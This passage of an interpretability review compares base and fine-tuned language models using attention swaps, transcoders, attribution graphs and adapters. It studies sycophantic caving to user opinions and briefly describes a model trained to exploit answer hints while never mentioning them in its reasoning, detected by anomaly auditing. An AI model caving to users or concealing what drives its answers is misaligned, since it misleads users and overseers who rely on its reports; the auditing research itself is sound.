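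Seven of the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads and nine of its ten strongest retrieval heads were also among the ten strongest in the base model. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both models, about 0.12 on average. The tuned model's opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Comparing lists of important heads would miss most of this difference.

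The opinion heads' effect could have grown because they attend more to the opinion, because the opinion's features are stronger, or because later layers are more sensitive to the heads' output. Chen, Ying and colleagues replaced each head's whole output, which can't separate these possibilities. Their measure also divides each head's effect by the opinion's total effect in that model, so a doubled value means these heads account for a larger share of the total, which may not have grown. This may be why the result is compatible with the plain-text comparison, where the tuned Llama caves less than its base model.

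### Would a comparison of features show the change?

Comparing average activations would probably reveal part of the change from base to chat model. The vector that makes the base model cave is itself an average activation difference, so an auditor who compared the two models at the last token of chat-formatted questions would find it without knowing anything about attention. But when Gupta, Zhang and Jin computed the vector from generic prompts instead of multiple-choice questions, it produced little caving (0.28), even though its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.7. An auditor who used generic text might therefore find a similar direction, steer with it, and conclude that it has little to do with sycophancy.

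*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and two others, also found a visible change in activations. They subtracted a model's average activations on questions where it resisted from its average on questions where it caved. Subtracting the resulting directions from the activations of five tuned models corrected 7 to 20 per cent of the answers on which they had caved. Base models contained much weaker versions of this signal, and the paper concludes that alignment tuning strengthens and reorients it. In OLMo-2, the largest change came with supervised tuning, when caving rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent.

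The later study gives a reason to doubt how much of this difference comes from tuning, because the earlier comparison gave the base models prompts in chat format. The signal was easiest to read between 55 and 74 per cent of the way through each tuned model, or roughly layers 18 to 24 of 32. In Llama, that is just after the main writer in layer 17. At this depth, a direction that distinguishes caving from resisting may be an effect of redirected attention rather than its cause.

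There is no direct evidence about how features change from DPO to RL. Gupta, Zhang and Jin did not train a crosscoder on these checkpoints, so their study doesn't show that one would miss the change. Shi and colleagues and Minder and colleagues found few exclusive features after reinforcement learning, which would fit a change in routing, but they studied other models and tasks. The two checkpoints' activations must differ at some layer, but a change that raises the probability of one option by 0.075 could easily leave every feature's relative decoder norm close to 0.5.

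### Attention shifts in a ranking model

Changed attention weights seem to matter more when fine-tuning teaches a model a new task. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B that scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. They restored the base model's attention weights in some layers and kept the LoRA updates everywhere else, including in all MLPs. They measured performance with NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant passage always comes first. The base model scored 0.20 and the tuned model scored 0.91.

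Keeping the attention updates only in six-layer windows between layers 10 and 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the base model, more than half of the full gain. This overstates attention's contribution because it includes the gain from the tuned MLPs. Removing the attention updates from layers 13 to 18 hurt performance the most, which is better evidence that the attention weights matter. In the sycophancy study, by contrast, restoring the old weights in the copied heads changed almost nothing.

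Attention patterns shifted in roughly the same layers. After tuning, words in the passage attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22, and attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19. Across six-layer windows, the rise in attention to rare words had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gain from keeping the updates in that window. Neighbouring windows share five layers, so there are far fewer independent data points than windows, and Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational. Restoring a layer's attention weights can also change both where its heads read and what they copy. The attention comparison is between the base model and the fully tuned one, whose MLPs changed too, so some of the shifts may again come from old weights responding to new inputs.

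## Can attribution graphs of two models be compared edge by edge?

An attribution graph records, for one prompt, which features are active in a model (the nodes) and how much each directly influences later features and the output (the edges). The graph relies on a learned substitute for the model's MLPs, so two models' graphs are comparable only if the substitute fits both models and uses the same features for both. For comparable graphs, looking for differences between edges seems to be the most direct test for rewiring.

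### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Because an MLP's response to one feature depends on what else is active, researchers replace its neurons with the sparse features of a transcoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

z = σ(Ex + c)

y ≈ ŷ = Dz + b

Each row of E is a feature's read direction (its encoder vector), and each column of D is a feature's write direction (its decoder vector). The function σ sets weak activations to zero, and c and b are offsets. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed this design so that researchers could describe circuits through MLPs in terms that don't depend on the input. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, points out that the dot product connecting two transcoder features is the same for every input when the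 path between them runs only through MLPs.

A model needs one such transcoder per layer, and similar features often turn up in several layers. The graph then fills with near-copies of the same node. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues reduces this duplication. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer l adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

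ŷₗ = D(1→l)z₁ + D(2→l)z₂ + … + D(l→l)zₗ

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute and storage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The stored activations for that run would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model built with their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate this figure. The models disagree partly because errors compound, as each layer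 receives a slightly wrong input from the layers before it.

A match on half the prompts is too poor for explaining individual answers, so the graph uses a corrected version, the local replacement model. For one prompt, researchers record the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction at every layer and position, and add it back:

error = y − ŷ

They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values on this prompt. The result reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, but only on this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the errors are specific to the input, so the recorded errors would be wrong if even one word changed.

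The attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the errors, and the possible next tokens. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph accounts for it. For transcoders that write to a single layer, the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = a × w, where w = e · Jd

Here a is the source's activation, d is the source's write direction and e is the target's read direction. J is the frozen Jacobian, the matrix that maps a vector written at the source to what arrives at the target through the residual stream and attention heads. It leaves out paths through MLPs because those appear in the graph as chains of features. If the only link is one attention head, J is that head's attention weight times WₒWᵥ, apart from normalisation. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its edge is the sum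 of one such term for each layer it writes to.

Freezing the patterns and scaling factors makes everything between two features linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges plus its offset. If a feature receives 1.2 from an opinion feature, 0.5 from a token and −0.3 from an error node, its incoming edges sum to 1.4. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a Gemma model that handles images as well as text. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a software library that computes the graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

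Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers usually prune it to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. When comparing two models, pruning has the same drawback as a fixed quota of edges, because a node just below the cut-off in one graph will seem to be missing. Comparing the graphs before pruning, or pruning both to a common set of nodes, would avoid this.

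### Splitting the change in an edge

Suppose the source and the target are active in both models. With a prime for the tuned model, the change in the edge between them splits exactly into two parts:

a′w′ − aw = a(w′ − w) + (a′ − a)w′

The first part comes from a changed connection and the second from a changed source. The invented cases below show why an auditor needs both.

| Case | Base edge, a × w | Tuned edge, a′ × w′ | Part from the connection | Part from the source |
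|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger connection | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Stronger source | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 6.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Both stronger | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Changes that cancel | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the first two cases the edge grows by the same amount, but the connection changes only in the first. In the last case the edge doesn't change, although the connection doubles in strength. Subtracting one graph's edges from the other's would give the wrong answer in two of these four cases.

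When both factors change, the split depends on the order in which they are changed. It is equally valid to multiply the change in w by the new activation, which in the third case gives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for the connection and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the source. The two versions differ by the joint effect of both changes, (a′ − a)(w′ − w) = 0.3. Averaging them gives 1.35 for the connection and 0.65 for the source. The choice matters little when one factor dominates, but when both change a lot, an auditor should report the joint effect separately.

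A change in w still does not prove that fine-tuning changed the weights between the two features. Suppose a head links them, with an attention weight of 0.2 in the base model and 0.32 in the tuned one, and e · WₒWᵥd is 2.5 in both. Then w rises from 0.5 to 0.8 entirely because of attention. As with the attention swaps between training stages, the cause could be a change in the query and key weights or in their inputs. The graph takes the frozen attention pattern as given, so it shows that more of the source feature reaches the target but not why the head attends more to that position.

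This gap shows up even within one model. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initial letters and on to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence in it. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads read. If fine-tuning changed an effect like this, the edges would show only the results of the change. A separate method, QK attributions, addresses where heads read by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

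### One transcoder for both models

The simplest way to align two graphs is to train a transcoder on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one. Feature 512 then has the same read and write directions in both graphs, and the change in a connection reduces to

w′ − w = e · (J′ − J)d

Changes to a head's value and output matrices enter J directly, and changes to its queries and keys enter through the attention pattern. Changes to the MLP weights don't enter J, because the transcoder replaces the MLP and has the same weights in both graphs.

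In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowered the weight from A, a stated opinion, to B, agreement, so that B fell from 1.6 to 0. Suppose an MLP computes B. A good transcoder trained on the base model still predicts 1.6, and the error node makes up the difference, −1.6 times B's write direction. If a later feature reads that direction with a weight of 0.5, it receives 0.8 from B and −0.8 from the error node. The total is correct, but the graph contains an active agreement feature that the tuned MLP no longer computes. The edge from A to B is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in both graphs. An auditor would notice only a larger error node, and its size alone doesn't identify the connection that changed.

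One remedy is to model the difference directly. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* keeps the base model's MLPs and trains sparse features to capture the change in their computation. Another option is to treat the misfit as a sign of change. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to exploit answer hints in multiple-choice questions. The model scored 98 per cent with hints and 38 per cent without, but never mentioned a hint in its written reasoning. They then used CLTs trained on the original model to detect anomalies in the tuned one. By the argument above, an unusual error could flag a changed MLP that an edge comparison would miss, though locating the connection would take further work.

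### Comparing graphs before and after a factual edit

A comparison method is easier to judge when we know in advance what changed. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) altered single facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, which makes small changes to the MLP weights of chosen layers (here 3 to 10 of 26). In their main example, the edited model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Rome" instead of "Paris". They computed attribution graphs for both models with the same 426,000-feature CLT, which other researchers had trained on the unedited model.

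They first checked whether this CLT still fits after the edit, using two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. It is stricter because influence can be lost to errors at every step of a path. If errors supply 10 per cent of every node's input on a path with three steps, completeness is 0.9 and the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73. At 20 per cent, completeness falls to 0.8 and the replacement score to 0.51.

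Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for unmodified small models. In Friedman and Song's tests, one edit lowered the replacement score by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06 on prompts about the edited fact. Both barely dropped on prompts about other subjects. The CLT therefore fits worst where the model has changed, which is where an auditor most needs it. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over more of the network, so it could affect the fit more or less than this edit did.

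Friedman and Song also tried fine-tuning the CLT on the edited model, but this recovered very little. Training stopped after only 100 steps in all 20 trials because the stopping rule depended on performance on general text, which one edit barely affects. Longer training on text about the edited fact might have worked better, though it could also have changed what the features mean.

Comparing which nodes are active is nearly useless without a filter. Over 500 edits, 94 per cent of the nodes in the edited graphs had been inactive before the edit, whereas only 27 per cent of the nodes in the original graphs became inactive. The shared nodes therefore make up about 73 per cent of the original graphs but only 6 per cent of the edited ones, so the edited graphs must be many times larger. A frozen transcoder probably activates many spurious features when it receives unfamiliar input. To remove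 them, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts that the edit should not affect, and kept only nodes whose change exceeded the 99th percentile of those changes. This left 14 per cent of the nodes that became active and 3 per cent of those that became inactive.

In the Eiffel Tower example, new nodes clustered in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", which are among the layers that MEMIT had changed, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. The lost nodes were mainly in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model had prepared its old answer. The features also fit the edit. Those that disappeared had been active on text about the Louvre and the Grand Palais, and the new ones included features for ancient Rome and the papacy. Two further edits, about the religion of the Taj Mahal and the maker of the Pentium II, produced the same arrangement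 of nodes. These three inspected cases are encouraging, but they don't show how often the comparison would succeed.

Some of the evidence for the location may come from the editing method. One feature in layer 7 was among the highest-ranked in 12 of 25 edits, although the edited facts were unrelated. It was active at the subject's position in the edited layers, and its typical texts had no clear theme. Friedman and Song suggest that it reflects the act of editing rather than the fact. Such a feature could help an auditor find where someone edited a model but not what they changed.

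To test whether the selected nodes matter, they raised the activations of new nodes in the unedited model and suppressed those of lost nodes. Across 24 edits, the top 5 per cent of new nodes raised the new answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit, by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of nodes chosen only for their influence in the edited graph. The two selections lowered the old answer's logit by similar amounts, 42.4 and 41.3. With the filter, the nodes chosen for influence alone lowered it more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8. A comparison thus seems more useful for finding what an edit has added than what it has removed, which is plausible because a graph of the unedited model already shows which features support "Paris".

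These successes all concern nodes. Friedman and Song tried six ways of ranking the nodes, and the only one based purely on edges did no better than a random choice. That ranking scores each node by how much its outgoing influence has been redistributed among its targets. A node's activation multiplies all its outgoing edges by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their proportions. The score therefore nearly isolates the connection part of the split above, although targets that enter or leave the graph also affect it.

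This score's failure doesn't show that comparing edges can't work, because MEMIT changes only MLP weights, and a frozen CLT can't register these as changed connections. The read directions, write directions and attention weights were the same in both models, so w could change only because attention patterns or normalisation responded to new inputs. This left almost no rewiring for the score to detect. A fairer test would be to make a known change to a head's value or output matrix and check whether the score singles out the affected edges.

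### Matching separate transcoders

If the base transcoder doesn't fit the tuned model, one can train a new one on that model. Changed MLP weights can then show up as changed read and write directions. But the two transcoders' features no longer line up, because the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes for sparse autoencoders.

Matching each feature to its most similar counterpart works only if a counterpart exists. Suppose the base transcoder has one feature for a stated opinion and the tuned one has two, one for praise and one for criticism. If the opinion feature is matched to the praise feature, its edge to agreement seems to disappear whenever a user criticises something, even though the same influence now runs through the criticism feature.

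*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that even two dictionaries for the same model differ a great deal. Li trained sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Leaving out the source activations, the graph between the two layers is a matrix of connections, W = EJD, where E holds the later dictionary's read directions, D holds the earlier dictionary's write directions, and J is the ordinary Jacobian of the layer between them, including the MLP.

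Instead of pairing features, Li wrote each direction from the first seed as a combination of a few directions from the second, so that D₁ ≈ D₂M and E₁ ≈ NE₂. If these were exact, one graph would translate into the other without any one-to-one matching:

W₁ = E₁JD₁ = N(E₂JD₂)M = NW₂M

On held-out text, this translation recovered 57 per cent of the first graph, measured by the squared size of its entries, while one-to-one matching recovered 22 per cent. Only a fifth of the write directions had a single direction in the other dictionary that could replace them.

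The choice of active features causes a further loss. Li's dictionaries keep the 32 features with the highest scores at each position and set the rest to zero. The translation recovered 85 per cent of the part of the first graph that involves active features when it could use all the features of the second dictionary, but 47 per cent when limited to the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73 per cent of the loss, compared with 11 per cent for a random tenth.

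An auditor who compared a base and a tuned model in this way could mistake such differences for effects of fine-tuning. To control for this, the auditor could train two transcoders on the base model with different seeds, compare their graphs, and count only differences between the base and tuned models that exceed this baseline. Starting both dictionaries from the same initial values may not be enough. Two of Li's runs shared initial values and differed only in the order of the training data, but restricting the translation to active features still lowered their score by 34 percentage points, almost as much as the 38 points between seeds. Starting from a fully trained base dictionary, as in stage-wise diffing, should keep the features closer together, though Li did not test this.

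### Joint training across models and layers

Like a crosscoder, a jointly trained dictionary avoids the matching problem but is biased towards shared features. It may therefore merge two features that are similar but not the same.

Using a single activation for both models also interferes with splitting an edge's change between connection and source. Suppose a feature's true activation is 4 in the base model and 5 in the tuned one, with an unchanged connection of 0.5, so its edges are 2 and 2.5. A crosscoder could give it a shared activation of 4.5 and write directions of length 0.89 and 1.11. The edges would still be correct, but because a′ = a, the split would attribute the whole change to the connection. Avoiding this would require encoding the two models' activations separately after training, as Shi and colleagues did in their study of reinforcement learning.

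Joint training has produced one direct comparison of circuits, in vision models. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended CLTs to pairs of large image classifiers and extracted a pruned circuit for each class of image. The features common to both models' circuits, typically a few hundred per pair, were enough to retain 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features per pair were shared in the dictionary but appeared in only one model's circuit.

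A feature-level diff would overlook this second group, because both models have the features but only one uses them enough for them to remain after pruning. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model weights shared concepts. The result doesn't establish rewiring in the narrow sense, because a feature could drop out of a circuit when it is less active as well as when its connections are weaker. Some features may also lie close to the pruning threshold in both models. The image classifiers are not versions of one model before and after fine-tuning, so the numbers provide little evidence about how much fine-tuning changes a model. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without any gradient-based training in the second model, which suggests that the shared features can play similar roles in both.

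### Graphs that match the output but not the mechanism

Every comparison so far assumes that each graph describes its own model correctly. The local replacement model matches the original model exactly on its prompt because error nodes make up the difference, but it may still compute the answer differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point. They tested their graphs by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses were generally of the kind predicted, with some deviations.

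In small artificial models, researchers can compare a transcoder with the true mechanism. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread considers a network that computes absolute values with two neurons, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. It argues that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs while using a different mechanism. For instance, if one number recurs often in its training data, a transcoder might devote a feature to that number and store its absolute value. A true description of the network would not include that feature.

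Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps. The CLT can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. Suppose the real chain is A to B to C, and the CLT lets A write directly to C's layer. If fine-tuning weakens either the link from A to B or the link from B to C, a new CLT would show a weaker direct effect of A. An auditor would correctly learn that A matters less but could not tell which link had changed. There is preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Running both kinds on both models would at least show which changes depend on the choice of transcoder.

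The edges are also computed as if the set of active features stays the same. Li tested this by setting one feature to zero and observing the next layer's sparse autoencoder. In five public pairs of dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active, the set of active features changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In the main pair, the standard graph's predictions of the new activations had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Reselecting the active features after each predicted change reduced the error to 0.121.

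The size of the problem depends on how a dictionary selects its features. If only a fixed number of features can be active at once, one feature can displace another. In a dictionary that keeps every positive activation, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs use a separate threshold for each feature, so features don't displace one another, but a feature's activation still jumps from zero at its threshold. Li did not measure how much this jump affects a CLT's graph.

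A small shift from fine-tuning could have the same effect as one of these interventions. Suppose a feature's threshold is 1, its input is 0.98 in the base model and 1.02 in the tuned one, and its connection to a later feature is 0.5 in both. Its activation jumps from 0 to 1.02, and an edge of 0.51 appears in the tuned graph. The split correctly assigns the new edge to the source, but a 0.04 change in input now looks like a new part of the circuit. Checking the feature's input in the base model, as well as its activation, would show how small the change was.

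Features that switch on or off may also matter less to the model than the graph suggests. When Li put the more accurate predictions back into the model, they gave worse estimates of how an intervention would change its choice between singular and plural verbs. Their average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for assuming no change. A change in the reconstruction error cancelled much of the apparent jump. If the same happens between a base and a tuned model, a feature that appears in only one graph and an error node that changes in the opposite direction may together have little effect.

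## What does a sparse model of the changed MLP computation show?

If an attribution graph of the tuned model uses the base model's transcoder, any change to the MLPs ends up in the error nodes, which don't show what changed. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward, Icard and Potts (2026) train sparse features to model the change itself. They keep the base model's MLPs and attach a small transcoder, called an adapter, to each one. The base MLPs still supply everything else, so the adapter's features only have to describe what fine-tuning changed.

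### A base MLP plus an adapter

In each layer, the adapter T reads the same input x as the base MLP and adds its output to the MLP's:

MLP(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP′(x)

T(x) = Dz + b, where z = max(0, Ex + c)

As before, E holds the read directions and D the write directions. The attention heads, embeddings and normalisation come from the tuned model. One layer of the resulting replacement model therefore computes

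u = ĥₗ₋₁ + Attn′(ĥₗ₋₁)

ĥₗ = u + MLP(u) + T(u)

where ĥₗ is the replacement model's residual stream after layer l. Training changes only the adapters.

An MLP's output can differ between two models because its weights changed or because its input did. With x for the base model's input and x′ for the tuned model's, the difference is

MLP′(x′) − MLP(x) = [MLP′(x′) − MLP(x′)] + [MLP(x′) − MLP(x)]

The adapter models only the part of the change due to the new weights, MLP′(x′) − MLP(x′). The base MLP still runs and supplies the old weights' response to the new input. The attention swaps between training stages could not separate the effect of new weights from the effect of new inputs for queries and keys.

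A rewired connection can also appear in an adapter. In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowered the weight from A, a stated opinion, to B, agreement, so that B fell from 1.6 to 0 when A was 2. Suppose an adapter feature reads A with a weight of 0.9 and an offset of −0.2, and writes the opposite of B's direction. When A is 2, its activation is 1.6, which cancels what the base MLP writes. The feature is new, but an auditor can tell from its read and write directions that it represents a weaker connection between two old features.

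The change in an MLP's computation seems to be much simpler than the computation as a whole. Hu and colleagues trained adapters with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, while dictionaries that reconstruct everything typically need 20 to 200.

### Why matching the output is not enough

Training compares the replacement model with the tuned model in several ways. The output loss is the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero when they are equal. The hidden-state loss compares the residual streams after every layer:

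hidden-state loss = Σₗ ‖ĥₗ − hₗ′‖² / ‖hₗ′‖²

Training also applies a sparsity penalty like the crosscoder's.

These losses could still allow adapters that misrepresent individual layers. If the adapter in layer 5 writes too much of some direction and the adapter in layer 6 removes the excess, the output is correct but neither adapter describes its own layer accurately. The hidden-state loss discourages this, but it penalizes all errors of the same size equally. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the error has length 0.1, so the loss is 0.0001. If a later feature reads the error's direction with a weight of 0.1, its input changes by 0.01, which is harmless, but with a weight of 20 its input changes by 2.

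The bridging loss measures how much such an error affects the final output. It runs the replacement model up to some layer k, passes the result through the tuned model's remaining layers, and compares the final probabilities with the tuned model's own. It also does the reverse, starting with the tuned model and finishing with the replacement. Doing this at every layer would take a lot of compute, so each training step uses one randomly chosen k.

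The idea comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained a transformer whose weights were mostly zero to imitate an ordinary one, and had to learn maps, called bridges, to translate between the two models' activations. The adapters need no such maps because the replacement model and the tuned model use the same residual stream.

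With 28 layers, there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to choose each layer from one model or the other. The bridging loss trains directly on only the 54 combinations that switch between models once. Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without this loss. The hidden-state error stayed very low, but the output diverged more when they replaced only some of the tuned model's layers, especially the last ones. With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always did less damage than replacing all. This is good evidence that each adapter approximates the change in its own layer, though a layer's output can be right even if the features behind it differ from the real mechanism.

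### A test on a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Hu and colleagues studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers made it by distillation, training the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues gave each of the distilled model's 28 layers an adapter with 8,192 features, or about 229,000 in total. They trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, QwQ-32B.

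Two other models serve as reference points for the adapters' performance. The hybrid model combines the base model's MLPs with the rest of the tuned model, so it is the replacement model without adapters. The skyline is the hybrid with its MLPs retrained in full to match the tuned model, and it gives an estimate of the best achievable result. The top-1 error in the table is the share of positions where a model's most likely next token differs from the tuned model's. The last column gives the share of benchmark answers that Hu and colleagues cut short because the text had become repetitive.

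| Model | MLPs | Other weights | Top-1 error | Answers cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base | Base | 39.2% | not given |
| Hybrid | Base | Tuned | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Sparsest adapter, 0.1 active features per layer | Base plus adapter | Tuned | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Densest adapter, about 10 active features per layer | Base plus adapter | Tuned | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Skyline | Retrained | Tuned | 8.5% | 1.2% |
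| Tuned model | Tuned | Tuned | 0% | 0.2% |

Retraining the MLPs in full removes 20 percentage points of the hybrid's error, and the densest adapter removes 19.3. The sparsest adapter removes 14.9 points with about three active features per token across the whole model. Each adapter also adds its constant offset b to every token, which may account for some of the improvement. Running the adapters with all features removed would show how much.

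On three mathematics tests and one science test, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that distillation had added. Their answers were about as long as the tuned model's, from around 4,000 tokens on the easier MATH500 problems to 13,000 on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students. The skyline fell short of the tuned model by a similar amount, so Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the different training transcripts.

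### How much do attention and embeddings explain alone?

The tuned attention and embeddings are not enough for reasoning, so the MLPs are worth studying. Without an adapter, the hybrid reduces the top-1 error by 10.7 points, so the tuned weights clearly matter, but its answers average only about 1,240 tokens and it solves 5 per cent of the AIME problems. Putting worked examples in the prompt lowered its average accuracy over the four tests from 29 per cent to 16 or less. Retraining the normalisation weights hardly changed that accuracy.

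The hybrid may fail partly because its tuned attention heads receive inputs they were never trained on. Nearly a third of its answers degenerate into repetition, which suggests such a mismatch. The tuned heads could therefore contribute more to reasoning than a hybrid with base MLPs can show.

Experiments on a smaller pair of models support this caution. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) transplanted weights from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into its base model. Transplanting only the attention heads' output matrices raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved from 6.7 to 20 per cent, a gain of four problems out of 30. The tuned model solved 23.3 per cent. Transplanting only the MLPs produced repetitive nonsense. In the 7B pair, transplanting the output matrices helped little, which is consistent with the hybrid's poor results. Shao and Wu suspect that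 mismatched normalisation is the cause, though transplanting the normalisation weights as well did not solve the problem.

Attention can do much more when it is trained to work with unchanged MLPs. Shao and Wu trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning transcripts, changing only the attention output matrices, the embeddings, the normalisation and the final output step. It solved 36.7 per cent of the AIME problems, up from 16.7 and the same score as training all the weights. Training all the weights still did better on a set of difficult science questions, scoring 59.1 per cent compared with 52.0. A model can therefore learn to reason in writing without changing its MLPs. The hybrid shows only that this particular distilled model relies on its MLP changes.

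Comparing circuits whose nodes are whole components can miss those changes. *Thinking Sparks!* analysed distilled Qwen models, including the 7B pair, and found that all the base model's MLP nodes remained in the circuit after distillation, along with about two thirds of its attention heads. By that measure the MLPs had not changed, yet restoring their base weights almost eliminates the reasoning behaviour. The attention heads new to the circuit mattered less consistently. Disabling a few of them in the 7B model lowered its score on one test from 81.9 to 78.3 per cent but raised its AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

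### Why does the model write "Wait"?

Reasoning models often write words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" and then check or reconsider their work. Hu and colleagues studied where these words come from, using an adapter with an average of 1.4 active features per layer. They gave the replacement model a problem from AIME 2025, which is to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly found the bases, 21 and 49, and their sum, 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

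They then computed an attribution graph for this token. Unlike the graphs described earlier, this one has nodes only for adapter features and tokens, not for the base model's computation. An edge includes influence both through the base MLPs and directly through the residual stream. The graph needs no error nodes because the replacement model, not the tuned one, generated the text.

The strongest contributions to "Wait" came from hesitation output features, whose write directions promote words like "Wait". The few other adapter features that influenced them were template features, which are active only on the formatting tokens around the user's message and at the start of the model's reply. The remaining influence came from the text's tokens without passing through another adapter feature, so the hesitation features seem to rely mainly on representations that the base MLPs already help to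 build. Earlier occurrences of "Wait" also promoted the word directly, probably because the base model's weights copy repeated patterns.

The number 70 had no meaningful influence in the graph, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt about it. Graphs for other occurrences of "Wait" looked similar, including one in the middle of a solution and one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model. The model may therefore produce "Wait" more out of habit than because it has detected a problem. A check could still have affected where the attention heads read, which an attribution graph doesn't explain.

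### Removing and adding features

To test this account, Hu and colleagues searched all the adapter's features for the two types. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promotes most, and found 4,812. They counted a feature as a template feature if at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations were at one fixed position in the chat format, and found 811. Together, the two types make up 2.4 per cent of the adapter's features. The hesitation list probably includes some features that have little to do with hesitation, since "but" is a common word.

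They removed each set from the full adapter and, in a separate test, added it to the hybrid. The table shows how often the resulting models wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

| Features removed or added | Removed from the full adapter | Added to the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | near 0 |
| Template features | not given | 0.2 |
| Hesitation output features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 8.2 |

Removing the output features was almost guaranteed to make the word rarer, because these features were chosen for promoting such words. Adding features is more informative. If the sets acted independently, adding both would give a rate of about 1.7, but the actual rate was almost five times as high. This supports the edge from template features to output features in the graph. Random sets had smaller effects, even with 50,000 features.

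The additions show only that these features are sufficient in combination with the tuned attention, which the hybrid already has. Template features are active at the start of the text, and hesitation features may be active thousands of tokens later, so attention heads have to carry the signal between them. The same features might do much less with the base model's attention weights.

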